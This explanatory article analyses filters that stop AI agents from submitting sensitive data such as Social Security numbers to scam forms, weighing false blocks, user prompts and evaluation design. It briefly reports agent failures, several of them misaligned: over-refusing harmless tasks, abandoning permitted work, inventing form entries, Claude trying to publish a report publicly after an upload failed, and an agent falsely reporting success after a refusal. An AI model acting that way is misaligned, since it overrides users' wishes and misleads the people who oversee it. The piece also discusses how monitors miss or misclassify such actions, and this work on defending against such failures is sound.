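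The remaining option is declassification, which means deliberately removing a restriction. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems will need it however well developers design them. For the message about the shoes, someone or something has to decide that "size 42" is safe to send, and in SPIDES and Flowsh the user decides.

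## How much legitimate work does a filter stop?

Some legitimate forms require a Social Security number. A bank needs it to open an account, a tax office to process a return, and a new employer to run payroll. Scammers imitate all three, so the presence of critical data in a payload isn't enough to decide whether to block the submission. A filter that used only this test would block some of the most important forms its user fills in.

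### What a correct decision would be

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. A patient can tell a doctor about an illness in confidence, but the doctor can't pass the same facts to the patient's employer.

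| Who receives the Social Security number | Purpose | Does it fit the norms? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's bank | Opening an account | Yes |
| A new employer | Payroll | Yes |
| The shop | Refunding a pair of shoes | No |
| A stranger imitating the bank | Opening an account | No |

A narrower test is whether the task needs the data. *AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that should use a Social Security number to file taxes but not to buy groceries. In each of the paper's 246 tasks, an agent received an instruction, such as filling in a shop's contact form, and a chat or document that mixed the necessary facts with irrelevant private ones. A judging model checked whether the agent typed any of the irrelevant private facts into the site.

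With GPT-4o, the agent leaked sensitive data in 36% of tasks. Privacy instructions with worked examples cut this to 8.5%, but task completion fell from 45.5% to 41.5%, mostly because the agent refused harmless tasks. The researchers also had a model check the final output, much as a submission filter would, but found the results unsatisfactory.

A filter could ask a separate model whether a task needs the data, but the answer may be unreliable. Zharmagambetov and colleagues report that models do better on privacy when asked about it than when acting as agents. However, their comparison table appears to list the agents' task-completion scores instead of their privacy scores. With the privacy scores from the main results, GPT-4o still did better when asked (92%) than when acting (64%), but both Llama models did better when acting.

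The necessity test also can't catch the stranger imitating the bank, because opening an account does require the number, so a correct decision also depends on who the recipient is. Necessity itself can be hard to judge from a request like "Claim my refund for the shoes", which mentions no data. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this difficulty as one of the remaining obstacles to limiting what agents share.

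### Which fields should the agent fill in?

Honest sites often ask for more than they need. For *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) built ten phone apps that recorded every entry an agent made. Some forms had an optional personal field, such as date of birth, between two required ones. Filling in these optional fields was the most persistent failure across five models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 82.8% of tasks, but only 47.2% with an acceptable privacy score. The best model on this joint measure reached 47.6%.

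Blocking a whole form because of one unnecessary field would stop a lot of legitimate work. A filter could clear that field and send the rest. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four kinds of form, including a shop return. The user supplied a summary that lacked one detail the form had a field for, but the agent could still reach more sensitive records. A field counted as necessary only if the honest version of the form required it or the task could not succeed without it.

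Just before submission, a separate model compared the form with the user's summary and cleared any optional field whose contents didn't come from the summary. The over-disclosure score, which combines how many kinds of private data the agent sent and how sensitive they were, fell from 32.4% to 1.2%. Task completion stayed at 65%.

The check could hardly have changed completion, because it never alters a required field. This is also its main weakness against scams, since the site decides which fields are required. The scammer behind the fake refund page could mark the Social Security number as required, and the check would let the agent submit it. Cheong and colleagues didn't test this, because their manipulative sites kept the same required fields as the honest ones. For critical data, a filter needs its own rules for what a refund requires.

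### One harmful submission in a thousand

Suppose that agents make 10,000 submissions containing critical data, and 10 of them are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

- harmful submissions stopped: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- legitimate submissions stopped: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- share of stops that are correct: 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

The filter stops about ten legitimate submissions for each harmful one, even though both of its error rates look low. These rates are illustrative, and the table shows how different rates change the result.

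| Harmful, of 10,000 | Share caught | False-block rate | Harmful stopped | Legitimate stopped | Correct stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 70% | 1% | 7 | 100 | 7% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1 | 95% | 1% | 1 | 100 | 1% |

When harm is rare, the share of stops that are correct depends far more on the false-block rate than on the catch rate. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins. In an example with a million log records and two break-ins a day, even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

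Published tests of agent monitors can hide how many of their alerts are false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. When the attack rate was set to 2%, one apparently good detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of correct alerts varied from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless cases resembled attacks, as a real bank form does.

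### When asking stops working

Asking the user instead of blocking would rescue many of the 100 legitimate submissions. With the best prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and 85.8% of legitimate ones. If those rates applied here, the results for 10,000 submissions would be:

| Policy | Harmful submissions sent | Legitimate submissions refused | Prompts |
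|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter blocks | 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Filter asks | 2.8 | 14 | 109 |
| User decides on every submission | 2.4 | 1,419 | 10,000 |

Asking the user only about the submissions the filter flags is nearly as safe as asking about all of them, and leads to about a hundredth as many prompts and wrong refusals. In practice, people would probably approve a larger share of both safe and unsafe requests than in the experiment, because half of the experiment's requests were unsafe.

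If someone's agent makes 100 such submissions a year, a 1% false-block rate means about one prompt a year, which is no burden. A 10% rate means about ten prompts a year, and only one in 106 would concern a harmful submission. If one security officer handled the prompts for a company's 10,000 daily submissions, a 1% rate would produce 109 prompts a day, nearly all false alarms.

Axelsson thought that most operators would stop trusting a system well before half of its alarms were false. By that standard, the filter in the example would need a false-block rate below about 0.1%. Axelsson's estimate comes from studies of industrial plants, and people may be more patient with one prompt a year about their own bank account.

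More prompts can also make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 decisions. When the system prompted the reviewer about every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it prompted the reviewer about 64% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows how extra prompts could reduce safety but doesn't establish the best rate for real people.

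Whether to block outright depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the original example, blocking is worthwhile if a harmful submission does more harm than about 10.5 false blocks. Turan treats each of the worst misses as equal to 50 false alarms, which would easily justify the filter. But some false blocks do more harm than others, since a blocked tax return could mean a missed deadline, while a blocked shoe refund wastes a few minutes.

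### Measured false alarms

*Browser Immune System (BIS)* (Mayoral-Vilches and Worrel, 2026) describes a browser extension that runs a small language model on the user's computer. The extension prompts the model with up to seven yes-or-no questions about parts of a page, such as whether a script captures keystrokes. It gives the page a red verdict if the model returns a confident "yes" to any of them.

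On eight purpose-built sites, the extension gave the right verdict seven times, with no false alarms on the two harmless sites. On the public web, it gave red verdicts to example.com, a placeholder page with one paragraph, and to Wikipedia's article on security. Both load a script from a separate file, as almost every page does. A legitimate login page also got a red verdict, because the model returned "yes" to the keystroke question for any form that collected a password.

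These are only three pages, but the same cause would affect much of the web. A filter that stopped submissions from red pages would block ordinary logins. Mayoral-Vilches and Worrel say the extension is not ready to be used as a filter, and they plan to restrict the keystroke question to scripts.

Other checks vary widely:

- *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a content-safety model, on prompt injections. It caught 54% and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases.
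- *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 legitimate actions by default and 18 at its maximum security setting. Fourteen of the 18 came from a classifier that had learned to spot injected text, not to judge actions such as sending an email.
- *SkillGuard* (2026) denies any permission that an agent's add-on has not declared. Completion of harmless tasks fell by 6.5%.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code. Anthropic measured the rate of false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the rate of misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. The last two columns apply those rates to the example of 10 harmful submissions in 10,000.

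| Version | False blocks | Misses | Harmful stopped | Legitimate stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast first stage alone | 8.5% | 1.8% | 9.8 | 849 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 5.7% | 9.4 | 40 |

The second stage would let through 0.4 more harmful submissions and save about 809 legitimate ones. However, the full classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of Claude overstepping what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The 0.4% rate may also be too optimistic for a submission filter, because a bank form looks more like theft than most ordinary programming commands do.

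### What happens in everyday use

The 2026 field data also come from programming agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing model in OpenAI's Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

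Asking a person about all 720 would have meant roughly 100 interruptions for every denial. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven denials were mistakes. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include at least one denial, but it doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones there either.

Because auto mode prompts users less often, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic also found that before auto mode became the default, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

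### Block, ask or remove a field

The filter doesn't have to treat every suspicious submission the same way. On the refund form, the choices work out like this:

| Response | On the fake refund page | If the real shop asks for an unnecessary number | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the form | Nothing leaves | No refund until someone intervenes | Lost work |
| Ask the user | The user may approve | The user can decline or find another way | Careless approval |
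| Remove the Social Security and card numbers | The scammer still gets a name and email | The refund can go through if the fields are optional | A required field stays empty |

Removing a field works best when the recipient is trustworthy and the field is optional. If the field is required, the agent may enter something else. In tests by Cheong and colleagues, when job applications asked for an email address that wasn't in the user's summary, three models invented one in every run. When instructions restricted what the models could send, two entered placeholders such as "N/A" in required travel fields, and the bookings failed.

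Agents can ask the user for missing information instead of inventing it. In an example from *Fara-1.5*, the user had authorised the agent to submit a feedback form but left out a required comment. The agent asked for the comment, entered it word for word and submitted the form without asking for permission again. A filter that removes a required field could similarly tell the agent to ask the user for a value.

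### When the filter itself fails

A filter sometimes produces no verdict. One of the eleven public pages in the Browser Immune System test never finished loading, so it received none. The extension's model also can't run in a browser without access to the graphics processor. Even when the extension works, the user may have to wait, since it took 13.8 seconds to scan the Wikipedia article.

A system "fails open" if it allows actions when a check breaks, and "fails closed" if it refuses them. Suppose the filter returns no result for 1% of the 10,000 submissions. Failing closed would stop about 100 more legitimate ones, while failing open would let through only 0.1 more harmful ones on average, if failures were random.

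An attacker could deliberately make the filter fail whenever an agent visits, using a scam page that never finishes loading or is too long to scan in time. If the filter failed open, all 10 harmful submissions could get through. It should fail closed for critical data, but it can still let other submissions go. A simple search for the customer's stored numbers could keep running when a more complicated check fails, and would identify which submissions to hold.

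### What the agent does after a refusal

When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, Claude receives an instruction to find a safer way and not to get around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in, and if nobody is available, the process ends. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a similar rule. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

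For the refund, a good alternative would be to find the shop's real site through the order confirmation, while putting the Social Security number in the comments box would be a bad one. In one incident at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

Each retry also gives a harmful submission another chance. If a filter misses 5% of harmful attempts independently, the chance that at least one of three gets through is

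1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

A fixed rule gives the same answer to an identical payload, but the agent may change the payload between attempts.

Agents can also give up too easily. *AgentGuard* (2026) found that in 55 of 300 runs, its rules for a programming agent led the agent to abandon harmless work it could still have done. An agent may also report success after a refusal, as one did in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, which is another reason for the filter to notify the user itself.

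### What a fair evaluation would report

A filter can look good on any single measure, so a fair evaluation should report at least four results from the same runs:

| Measure | What to count on the refund task |
|---|---|
| Harm delivered | Runs in which critical data reached the wrong server, including after retries and user approvals |
| Legitimate tasks completed | Refunds that reached the real shop with the correct details and no unnecessary data |
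| Prompts per task | Every request for the user's approval, including repeated ones |
| Delay | Extra time for checks, retries and the user's decisions |

The evaluation should compare these results with the same agent working without a filter. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the filter or the agent caused an unfinished task. For example, the Verifiable Action Card's 78% completion rate is hard to interpret without knowing that the baseline was 80%. Defences that don't use a filter should be compared with a baseline too, since ScamWorld's warning also prevented some legitimate completions.

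The legitimate tasks should include submissions to banks, tax offices and employers that need critical data. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) pairs risky tasks with harmless counterparts and counts any unnecessary block, rewrite or request for review as a false positive. It reports task completion separately, because a user may approve an unnecessary request for review and still get the work done.

Completion checks also have to test for extra data. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), researchers made agent runs fill in a form field that the task had not requested. WorkArena's automatic checker, called once after submission, passed all 36 valid runs. It would also pass an agent that claimed the refund but sent the shop an unnecessary identity number.

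The sample has to be large enough to detect rare false blocks. If a filter blocks none of *n* independent legitimate submissions, its false-block rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Parallax had no false blocks in 50 actions, so its rate could still be as high as about 6%. Showing that a filter's rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 legitimate submissions with no false blocks.
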